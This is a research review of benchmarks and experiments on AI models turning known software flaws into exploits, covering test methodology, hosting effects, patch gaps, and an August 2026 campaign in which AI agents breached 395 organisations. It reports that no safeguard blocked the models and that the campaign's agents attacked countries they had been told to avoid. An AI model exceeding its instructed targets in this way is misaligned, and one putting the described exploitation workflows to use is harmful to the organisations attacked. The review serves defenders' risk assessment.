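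| A provider's filter blocks the run | Not a valid run; repeat it with the filter off | Block, listed separately |
| The service switches to another model | Not a valid run | Counts, with the switch noted |
| The service breaks down | Repeat the run | Repeat the run and report how often this happened |

Under this scheme, GPT-5.4's capability result on ExploitGym is 54 successes, 36 refusals and 808 other failures. Its success rate is 6.0% of all tasks, or 6.3% of the tasks it didn't refuse. The first figure is the better headline because a model could raise the second by refusing the hardest tasks.

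A team that can't get approved access to a closed model should publish only the product result and leave the capability column blank. A zero would suggest that the model had been tested for capability and failed.

### Hidden differences in Erdem's runs

Erdem's 400 runs against one server show how easily a difference in test conditions can look like a difference between models. An early draft of the paper reported that Claude Sonnet 4 refused in 42% of its runs. Erdem then found in the logs that Claude hadn't refused at all. The scaffold had recorded 91 overload errors from Anthropic's service as refusals.

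The timing supports the correction. The errors came back in about half a second, while Claude's normal replies took 2.2 to 5.0 seconds, so the service probably rejected the requests before they reached Claude. In one run, Claude had already taken four steps of the attack when the fifth request failed.

Only 8% of Claude's requests failed, but the failures affected 42 of its 100 runs and ended 39 of them early. The scaffold didn't retry after this kind of error, and from the third step on, a single error ended the run.

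The outage may have changed which model came first. Claude succeeded fully in 61 runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 85, but errors cut short all 39 of Claude's unsuccessful runs, and all 58 of its error-free runs succeeded. The Wilson interval for Claude's true success rate, based on those 58 runs, starts at 94%, while Gemini's ends at 91%. The error-free runs may be a slightly favourable sample, since a run that was going badly lasted longer and had more chances to meet an error. Even so, Claude would probably have matched or beaten Gemini if the scaffold had retried after errors.

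Claude's published 61% success rate counts the runs interrupted by the outage as failures, which biases it downward. Erdem argues that the outage made the rate less precise without biasing it, but that would be right only if the analysis had dropped those runs.

The same errors made Claude look faster than Gemini. Claude's runs averaged 11.4 steps and Gemini's averaged 16.2, but Claude's average included runs dominated by these errors, which lasted only 3.2 steps on average. Among successful runs, the two models averaged nearly the same number of steps.

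Erdem ran the models one after another over about 60 hours, and all of Claude's runs fell within seven hours. Claude exploited the web shop in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, while no other model's results changed significantly over time. If Erdem had spread each model's runs over the whole period, the outage would probably have affected fewer of Claude's runs.

Erdem set the temperature to 0.3 for three of the models but left it out of the requests to Anthropic, so Claude ran at the default of 1.0. A higher temperature makes runs more varied, which could raise or lower the success rate and tends to help a model in any test that counts the best or fastest of several runs. Erdem therefore leaves Claude out of the comparisons of how varied the models' attacks were. Setting the same number for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because Anthropic's scale runs from 0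 to 1 and OpenAI's from 0 to 2.

The scaffold also gave the models different amounts of memory. The local model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, kept the full history of each run, while the three cloud models kept only their instructions and about the last five exchanges. In 57% of its runs, Qwen found a password in the file service and tried it on the remote login. Claude and Gemini never did. An agent can't reuse a password that has dropped out of its history, so the shorter history could have made the cloud models less successful. It doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o-mini had the same short history and reused the password in 49% of its runs. Keeping the full history also means the host has more text to process at every step.

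### Why speed depends partly on the host

The company or machine that runs an open-weight model affects how fast it works and how often it succeeds. Newer chips and fewer simultaneous users give faster replies. Many hosts also store the parameters at lower numerical precision to save memory. This rounding slightly changes the probability of each word, and one different word early in a run can change what the agent does afterwards. Heavy rounding can make the model worse overall.

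A host can also limit a model's context window, which is the most text it can take in at once. On the Fudan servers, Luo and colleagues found that some models with small context windows failed because a tool returned more output than they could read, which ended the run with an error. Anyone who hosts a model with a smaller window than it was built for can cause the same failure.

The host's software can also mishandle tool calls. A model writes each command in a particular format, which the software has to recognise before passing the command to the scaffold. If the software is set up for a different format, the command never runs and the agent loses a turn. A 1% error rate would waste only about two turns in a run of 200, but a host that gets the format wrong half the time could make a capable model look useless.

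When a test has a time limit, the speed of the host running a model can determine whether the model succeeds. Suppose an open-weight model needs 200 turns to exploit a target, and its commands take ten seconds per turn. If the host returns each reply in 15 seconds, the run takes 83 minutes. If the host needs 30 seconds, the run would take 133 minutes and fails under a two-hour limit, although the model would have written the same exploit.

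The time saved by faster generation depends on how much of a run the model spends writing. In Erdem's study, that share was much larger for Qwen than for Gemini, so doubling generation speed would have shortened a typical Qwen run by about 16% and a typical Gemini run by about 2%.

Researchers who host a model themselves can record all these settings. With a closed service, they usually can't see the hardware, the load or the precision. Rate limits differ between accounts, so two teams may measure different speeds for the same model. Some providers also hide the model's reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a slow response comes from long reasoning or a busy server.

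Settings for reasoning effort don't have a common scale either. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 ran at "max", Opus 4.7 and the GPT models at "xhigh", Gemini at "high" and GLM-5.1 at "auto". Wang and colleagues generally chose the highest setting each model offered, which is reasonable but doesn't guarantee equal effort.

Erdem warns that closed models can also change without notice, so nobody may be able to repeat the cloud runs exactly. Announced versions cause confusion too. Epoch AI explains that some early comparisons with GPT-5.5 described an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and that the comparison changed once testers had the April version. Researchers who keep a copy of an open-weight model can run the same parameters again years later.

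### Measuring the effect of the host

The main exploitation studies don't compare the same open-weight model on different hosts. Lee and Brumley found that connecting directly to a provider cut costs without changing scores, but that result doesn't show whether scores differ between hosts that run their own copies of a model.

ExploitGym and ExploitBench both tested GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, so their results give a rough idea of how unstable speed rankings can be. The figures below are average times divided by average numbers of calls or turns.

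| | GLM-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, seconds per model call | 29 | 16 |
| ExploitBench, seconds per turn until the agent reached the flawed code | 13 | 20 |

GLM-5.1 was the slower model in one study and the faster in the other. Within each study the two models used the same scaffold, so the scaffold alone can't explain the reversal. The commands the models ran, the load on each service and the account limits could all have contributed, so neither study is good evidence that one of these models is inherently faster.

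A team can measure the host's effect directly with a small trial, such as running one open-weight model three times on each of 20 targets on each of two hosts, for 120 runs in all. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between hosts would be about 18 percentage points, or more if results on the same target are correlated. A trial of this size would detect a serious fault, such as a host that mishandles tool calls, but not a small loss from rounding. It would also give a useful estimate of seconds per turn.

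Before the trial, the team can send each host a few hundred recorded requests and count the replies that don't contain a usable command. This takes minutes and needs no targets.

### How open-weight models have ranked

The Fudan study is the most favourable to open-weight models. Of the 19 models it tested, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, each breaking into nearly 70% of the servers. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking came next with a little over 50%, about the same as or slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The servers covered only 30 CVEs, so the gap between Kimi and GPT-5.2 could easily be chance.

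Comparing the averages of the two groups is misleading because many of the open-weight models are older. The eight closed models succeeded on an average of about 48% of the servers, and the eleven open-weight models on about 30%. All the closed models came out between October and December 2025, while seven of the open-weight models came out earlier, three of them in 2024. The four open-weight models from those same three months averaged about 38%, which roughly halves the gap. Of those four, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.7 succeeded on about half the servers, and two MiniMax models on about a quarter.

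The ExploitGym results look much worse for open-weight models. GLM-5.1, the only one tested, solved four tasks, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview. Each GLM-5.1 attempt cost only $6.39, but so few succeeded that each success cost about $1,435, compared with $259 for GPT-5.5.

However, most of that gap comes from Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. The other closed models solved 15, 12 and 7 tasks. The difference between GLM-5.1's four and Opus 4.7's seven could easily be luck, since each model had one run per task. Mythos Preview also wasn't on public sale, so its result shows what one company had in its laboratory rather than what closed models in general could do.

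### Do ready-made tools explain the difference?

On the Fudan servers, an agent could often succeed by identifying the vulnerable program and running an existing exploit. Even Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 open-weight model with the lowest score in the study, broke into a server with three secure services this way. It found Apache Druid, a database program, searched for it in the Metasploit toolkit, and ran the exploit listed there. In ExploitGym, agents had no special exploitation tools and had to turn a crash into an attack themselves.

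The toolkit probably also limited the best models, because a missing exploit hinders strong models as well as weak ones. This may be why Gemini and Claude finished so close together, and it would have helped Kimi avoid falling far behind them.

The flaws also differed. The Fudan servers had flaws in network software that let an attacker run commands remotely. ExploitGym's flaws are mostly errors in how a program handles memory, and exploiting them requires detailed reasoning about the program's internals. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a flaw with a ready-made exploit is easy to use even if writing that exploit took an expert weeks. Running the same models on the Fudan servers with the exploits removed would separate them.

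Models with stronger general ability also succeeded more often on the Fudan servers. For the 14 models with scores on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, the correlation between LiveBench score and success was 0.89 on servers with one secure service and 0.83 on servers with three. This fits the idea that success depends mainly on careful planning and correct tool use, where good open-weight models were already close to closed models of the same age.

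The way GLM-5.1 was run could explain part of its low score in ExploitGym. It ran in a coding tool that Anthropic built for Claude, on a slow service, with reasoning set to "auto". ExploitBench removes the first two possible causes, because it ran every model in the same plain scaffold and limited turns rather than time. GLM-5.1 still gained control inside the sandbox on only three bugs, compared with 10 to 16 for the four strongest public closed models. The other two open-weight models, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7, never gained control, and neither did Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model.

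These results suggest that the best open-weight models were close to most closed models of the same period when a ready-made exploit was available, but clearly behind the leading models when they had to write one. Ready-made tools and easier flaws probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Some of the rest arose because much stronger closed models came out in the months between them.

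### The standings by late 2026

Closed models have improved quickly since those tests. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym with production safeguards off. Leodex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public* reports that Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Figures from |
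|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100% | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 78.5% | 30.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 78% | Not given | Leodex |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | Ran its own code on 18 of 41 bugs | 17.5% | Lee and Brumley; Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 0 of 41 in the plain scaffold | 13.4% | Lee and Brumley; Wang and colleagues |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 0 of 41 | 0.4% | Lee and Brumley; Wang and colleagues |
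| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0 of 41 | Not tested | Lee and Brumley |

The ExploitBench percentages aren't directly comparable with the counts of bugs. If 78% and 78.5% are average shares of the 16 capabilities, like the scores Epoch AI plots, they could correspond to quite different numbers of complete exploits.

Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, or about 381 tasks. Whether this is comparable to Mythos Preview's 17.5% depends on the time limit and on whether OpenAI checked that each exploit used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's July version of the benchmark lacked that check. If Astra was scored without it, the fair comparison is with Mythos Preview's 25%, which counts captures by any route.

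Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is also hard to interpret, because the model scored only 39.0% on the internal version that OpenAI built from newer bugs. Those bugs may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training. Outside researchers can't test open-weight models on the internal version to compare them with Astra.

Anthropic reports in a later system card that its next model, Mythos 5.1, does substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks. This shows how Mythos 5.1 compares with Anthropic's own models, but not with Astra.

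The open-weight results in the table date from May, and the top closed results from September. Comparing them directly would overstate the gap, because open-weight models improve too. New models arrive so often that the ranking of the top models may also have changed by December. A fair comparison would test the latest models of both kinds on the same recent flaws in the same weeks.

Published standings can also change. In Lee and Brumley's paper of 15 May, one public model, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool, exploited one bug to run its own code. A week later, Cheng and colleagues reported that the leaderboard showed a model other than Mythos Preview had done so with two bugs. System cards change too. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised parts of it on 9 September. Anyone quoting such a figure should give the date they read it.

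### Settings to match or disclose

Some settings can be the same for every model. Others can't, and for those the team should publish what each model had.

| Setting | Match | Disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Filters off for every model in the capability result | The access programme, and any filters that stayed on |
| Version | One fixed version throughout | The exact model name and dates of the runs; for open weights, a fingerprint of the file and its numerical precision |
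| Model that answered | The named model in every request | Any switch to another model |
| Scaffold and prompt | The same plain scaffold and wording in the main condition | Version numbers, and any extra instructions for one model |
| Reasoning effort | One rule, such as the highest setting each model offers | The setting for each model |
| Temperature | An explicit value in every request, where the service allows it | Each provider's range, and any defaults |
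| History | The same amount of past text and the same rule for summaries | The context limit on each host |
| Host | The same hardware and software for all self-hosted models | The provider or chips, the serving software, and the account's rate limits |
| Tool calls | A format test before the first run | The share of replies without a usable command |
| Provider faults | The same retry rule for every service | The number of errors, retries and repeated runs |
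| Schedule | Models take turns throughout the test period | Start and end times of every run |
| Number of runs | The same number counted for each model | Any extra runs, and the rule for leaving them out |
| Tester | The same team runs every model, where access allows | Which results came from a model's own maker |

ExploitBench handles unequal numbers of runs well. Anthropic's models had five runs per bug and the others had three, so Lee and Brumley counted only the three lowest-numbered runs for each Claude model. Counting all five would have given the Claude models two extra chances to succeed on every bug.

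## What the results say about real attacks

Even a fair comparison of exploit times tells defenders little unless they also consider how quickly they patch. Suppose one model needs an hour to exploit a flaw and another needs twelve. If a company takes 18 days to install the patch, an attacker has 431 hours to use the first model's exploit and 420 hours to use the second's. If the company patches within a day, the attacker has at most 23 hours or 12. When patching is slow, the number of flaws a model can exploit matters far more than its speed.

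### The patch gap

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a user's machine running it. For an open-source program such as Firefox, this gap has two parts. Every user is exposed from when developers add the fix to the public source code until the new version comes out. Each user then stays exposed until their machine installs that version. The source code of Windows is not public, so its gap starts when Microsoft publishes the patched files.

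Xiao and colleagues give examples of how slowly attackers used to exploit such gaps. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017, and in 2023 a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days that the security company Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit. These figures include any delay before the attackers started work, and WannaCry's creators reused an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency. Comparing them with the hours a model takes therefore exaggerates how much faster the work has become.

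Attackers may also be able to start before the fix is public. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, working from a rough idea of what the flaw was about. A test that measures time from the patch's release would miss this head start.

### Anthropic's comparison with patch schedules

Claude Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla released the version containing the fix for that vulnerability 18 days after the fix became public, and the median delay across all 18 patches was 19 days. In the fastest trials, the model produced all eight exploits in roughly 12 hours. If typical runs took ten times as long, all eight would still have been ready in about five days. Mozilla has since moved its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule, which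 shortens the delay but still leaves attackers far more than 12 hours.

On Windows, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the 21 flaws, each giving full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues compare the model's speed with that of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating a company's computers. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. By their account, the model would have finished all eight exploits before any device received the update.

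Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through at least one. Xiao and colleagues suggest that Microsoft may need to recalibrate its ratings, but crashes are weak evidence for that. They don't report how many of the eight full exploits came from the 14 low-rated flaws, which would be stronger evidence.

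Several conditions made these attacks easier than real ones:

- The model received one security fix at a time, with its severity rating. A real attacker watching Firefox's source code must first work out which changes are security fixes.
- The Firefox tests used the browser's script engine alone. In the full browser, that engine runs inside a process with few rights. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a complete attack combines a flaw in that process with another that escapes from it.
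- The Windows agent already had an ordinary account on the machine. An outsider would need another way in.
- Anthropic switched off the safeguards on its public models, and Mythos Preview was not on public sale.
- Nobody was defending the machines.

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the model exploited fewer than half the flaws in each set. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and the Windows exploits cost $15,700. These results fall short of their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon for a few thousand dollars. The comparison with patch schedules still holds, because an attacker may need only one of those exploits.

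### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran a test much closer to a complete attack. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, broke into all six Firefox versions in the test.

According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German news report on the experiment, the researchers gave GLM 5.3 a Firefox version, a few simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. They told it to look for fixes that were in the source code but not yet in the stable release. The model then worked alone, picking out the security fixes, which Mozilla describes as ordinary improvements, and deciding which flaws to combine.

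An attack succeeded if simply opening a web page in Firefox let the page read a file on the visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. This test is stricter than Anthropic's because the agent has to get past the full browser's protections. Anthropic had written that an earlier Firefox exploit by Claude worked only with some of those protections removed, and that Claude was not yet writing complete exploit chains.

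| | Anthropic, Firefox | Anthropic, Windows | Epoch AI, Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM 5.3 |
| Starting point | One known security fix | Files before and after the patch, and Microsoft's notice | All public changes to the source code |
| Success | Running code outside the script engine's limits | Full control, starting from an ordinary account | A web page that steals a file |
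| Result | 8 of 18 flaws | 8 of 21 flaws | 6 of 6 versions |
| Time | First in under 1 hour, all in about 12 | Hours | 12 hours at the fastest, with a limit of 48 |
| Cost | Not stated | About $2,000 per exploit | About $1,000 per version |
| Defenders' schedule | 18 days to the release | 7 days to reach 90% of devices | A new version about every 7 days |

The six versions were current from 17 September to 26 October, so each lasted a little under a week on average. An attack ready 12 hours after a release would have worked for about six more days, and one that took the full 48 hours would have worked for nearly five.

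The six-out-of-six result is weaker evidence than it looks. Every attack on the most recent versions also needed an unpublished flaw, and KIberblick reports that the model rediscovered the same one in each attempt. These attacks therefore combined an N-day with a zero-day, and their successes were not independent. Mozilla fixed the extra flaw in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, which Ament and colleagues expect to make further attacks harder. Their summary also omits the number of attempts and the typical time, so readers can't calculate a success rate or compare the model's speed with that of other models.

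The $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work overall, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. Some of that money went toward doing the research safely, but a real attacker would also need some trial and error, so the first attack would probably cost more than $1,000.

The same setup failed against Google's Chrome browser after about another $100,000 in spending. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might have succeeded.

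No provider's safeguards blocked the work, and the model never refused, although the researchers described the task as a security exercise. The result for GLM 5.3 on this task therefore shows both what the model can do and what users can get it to do through a provider. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If that lag persists, testing a restricted model gives defenders about half a year's warning before anyone can run an equally capable one.

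### What laboratory tests omit

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. Luo and colleagues say their score covers only gaining command-line access to one server. It leaves out moving on to other machines, gaining higher rights, and dealing with active defences or honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers). The table gives the likely effect of each omission.

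| Omission | As a guide to risk, the score is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Slightly too high for servers on the internet, more so for one chosen company | Scanning services list exposed servers, but a chosen company may not run the vulnerable program |
| Delivery | Too high for browser flaws, about right for exposed servers | Someone must open the attacker's page, while an exposed server accepts connections from anyone |
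| Detection | Too high | In a test, crashes and failed attempts have no consequences; on a real server they can alert the owner |
| Moving through a network | Too high as a guide to damage | The first machine may hold nothing valuable |
| Active defenders | Too high | They can block the attacker, disconnect the server or install the patch early |
| A human attacker's help | Too low | A person can choose targets, fix tools and restart a stuck agent |

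Most of these omissions make each individual victim look easier to attack than they are. Accounting for them doesn't lower the overall risk estimate in proportion, because an attacker can reuse a finished exploit. Suppose a model succeeds in only one run out of ten, but 1,000 servers are open to the resulting exploit. If the attacker can reach a fifth of them and the owners of half of those servers don't notice in time, the attacker gets into 100 servers, even after paying for nine failed runs.

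### Where tests understate ability

Short time limits and weak tools bias scores downward. GLM 5.3's fastest Firefox attack took 12 hours, so none of its attacks would have succeeded within a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's. The older GLM-5.1 used $6.39 of computing per ExploitGym attempt, while Epoch AI's attacks cost more than 150 times as much. The tasks also differed, so these figures don't show how well GLM-5.1 would have done with a larger budget. But a low score on a small budget is poor evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

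Defenders already use larger budgets. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a run that validated 948 flaws in Linux and wrote patches for them at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. The flaws were newly found, so this figure doesn't measure the cost of exploiting N-days. Each patch will also open a patch gap when it becomes public.

Luo and colleagues conclude that missing tools and mistakes in using them limit the strongest models on their servers more than poor reasoning does. An attacker can often fix this by downloading the missing exploit or correcting a bad configuration. The Fudan scores therefore probably underestimate what a skilled person working with a model could do, although they overestimate what an agent could do against an alert defender.

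These biases don't cancel out predictably. The missing defenders probably matter more for a well-defended company that patches within a day, while the short limit may matter more for a small firm that patches monthly and has nobody watching its server.

### An observed campaign

A campaign in August 2026 gives some idea of how long the omitted steps take. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to record attacks, describes it in *Agents Gone Wild*. An attacker used AI to develop exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printing. The attacker practised on a private copy of PaperCut while compiling a list of targets from an internet scanning service. PaperCut's makers had already confirmed attacks on both flaws and released emergency patches, so the flaws were N-days by then.

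Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* that the attacker went from an empty workspace to running code on a real victim's server in under four hours. That time includes the practice environment as well as the exploit. The attacker also prepared the target list in parallel, which probably added little time. Agents using a DeepSeek model in OpenAI's Codex tool then broke into at least 440 PaperCut installations at 395 organisations, including 11 organisations in 26 seconds.

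After breaking into the first server, the agents collected login details from 280 victims but gained domain administrator rights, which give control of the whole network, at only 12 organisations, or 3% of the total. Those takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. A score for breaking into the first server would have greatly overstated how often these agents could take over a network.

We can't calculate a success rate for the first step, because the 395 organisations are all victims and we don't know how many others the agents attacked unsuccessfully. The agents also broke into organisations in countries that the attacker had told them to avoid, including Russia and China. A benchmark with one permitted target is unlikely to reveal this kind of error.

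### Why only 1% of AI-discovered flaws were exploited

A July 2026 figure from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, seems much more reassuring. VulnCheck could confirm real attacks on 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI tools had helped discover (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). This was about the same as the rate for all vulnerabilities.

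The 1.3% concerns how people found the flaws, whereas a benchmark measures whether a model can exploit them. A flaw that a person finds and an AI agent then uses to attack a thousand companies doesn't count among the 14. The denominators also differ. A benchmark counts flaws that a model tried to exploit, while VulnCheck's 1,061 include many that attackers may never have tried, perhaps because few people use the software or an easier flaw was available. The figure could still be 1.3% even if a model could exploit all 1,061.

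The figure may also rise, because attackers had little time to use flaws published in May or June. For the flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Some attacks also go unnoticed.

VulnCheck's figures on timing are more relevant to the patch gap. The median of 80 days was down from 120 in 2025, which is consistent with attackers getting faster. But the share of these flaws that attackers exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, and the number exploited within 31 days stayed at roughly 200. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concludes that early exploitation has not grown as fast as the number of published flaws.

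VulnCheck listed nearly 500 exploited flaws for those six months. About 115 of them were under attack by the day of publication, and attackers first exploited roughly 85 more later in the first month. If models are making it faster to turn patches into exploits, this second group should grow. Attacks like Epoch AI's would add to the first group, because they use fixes that are visible in the source code before Mozilla publishes the CVE. VulnCheck's count ended in June, before the PaperCut campaign and the release of GLM 5.3, so it can't show whether either group has grown since.
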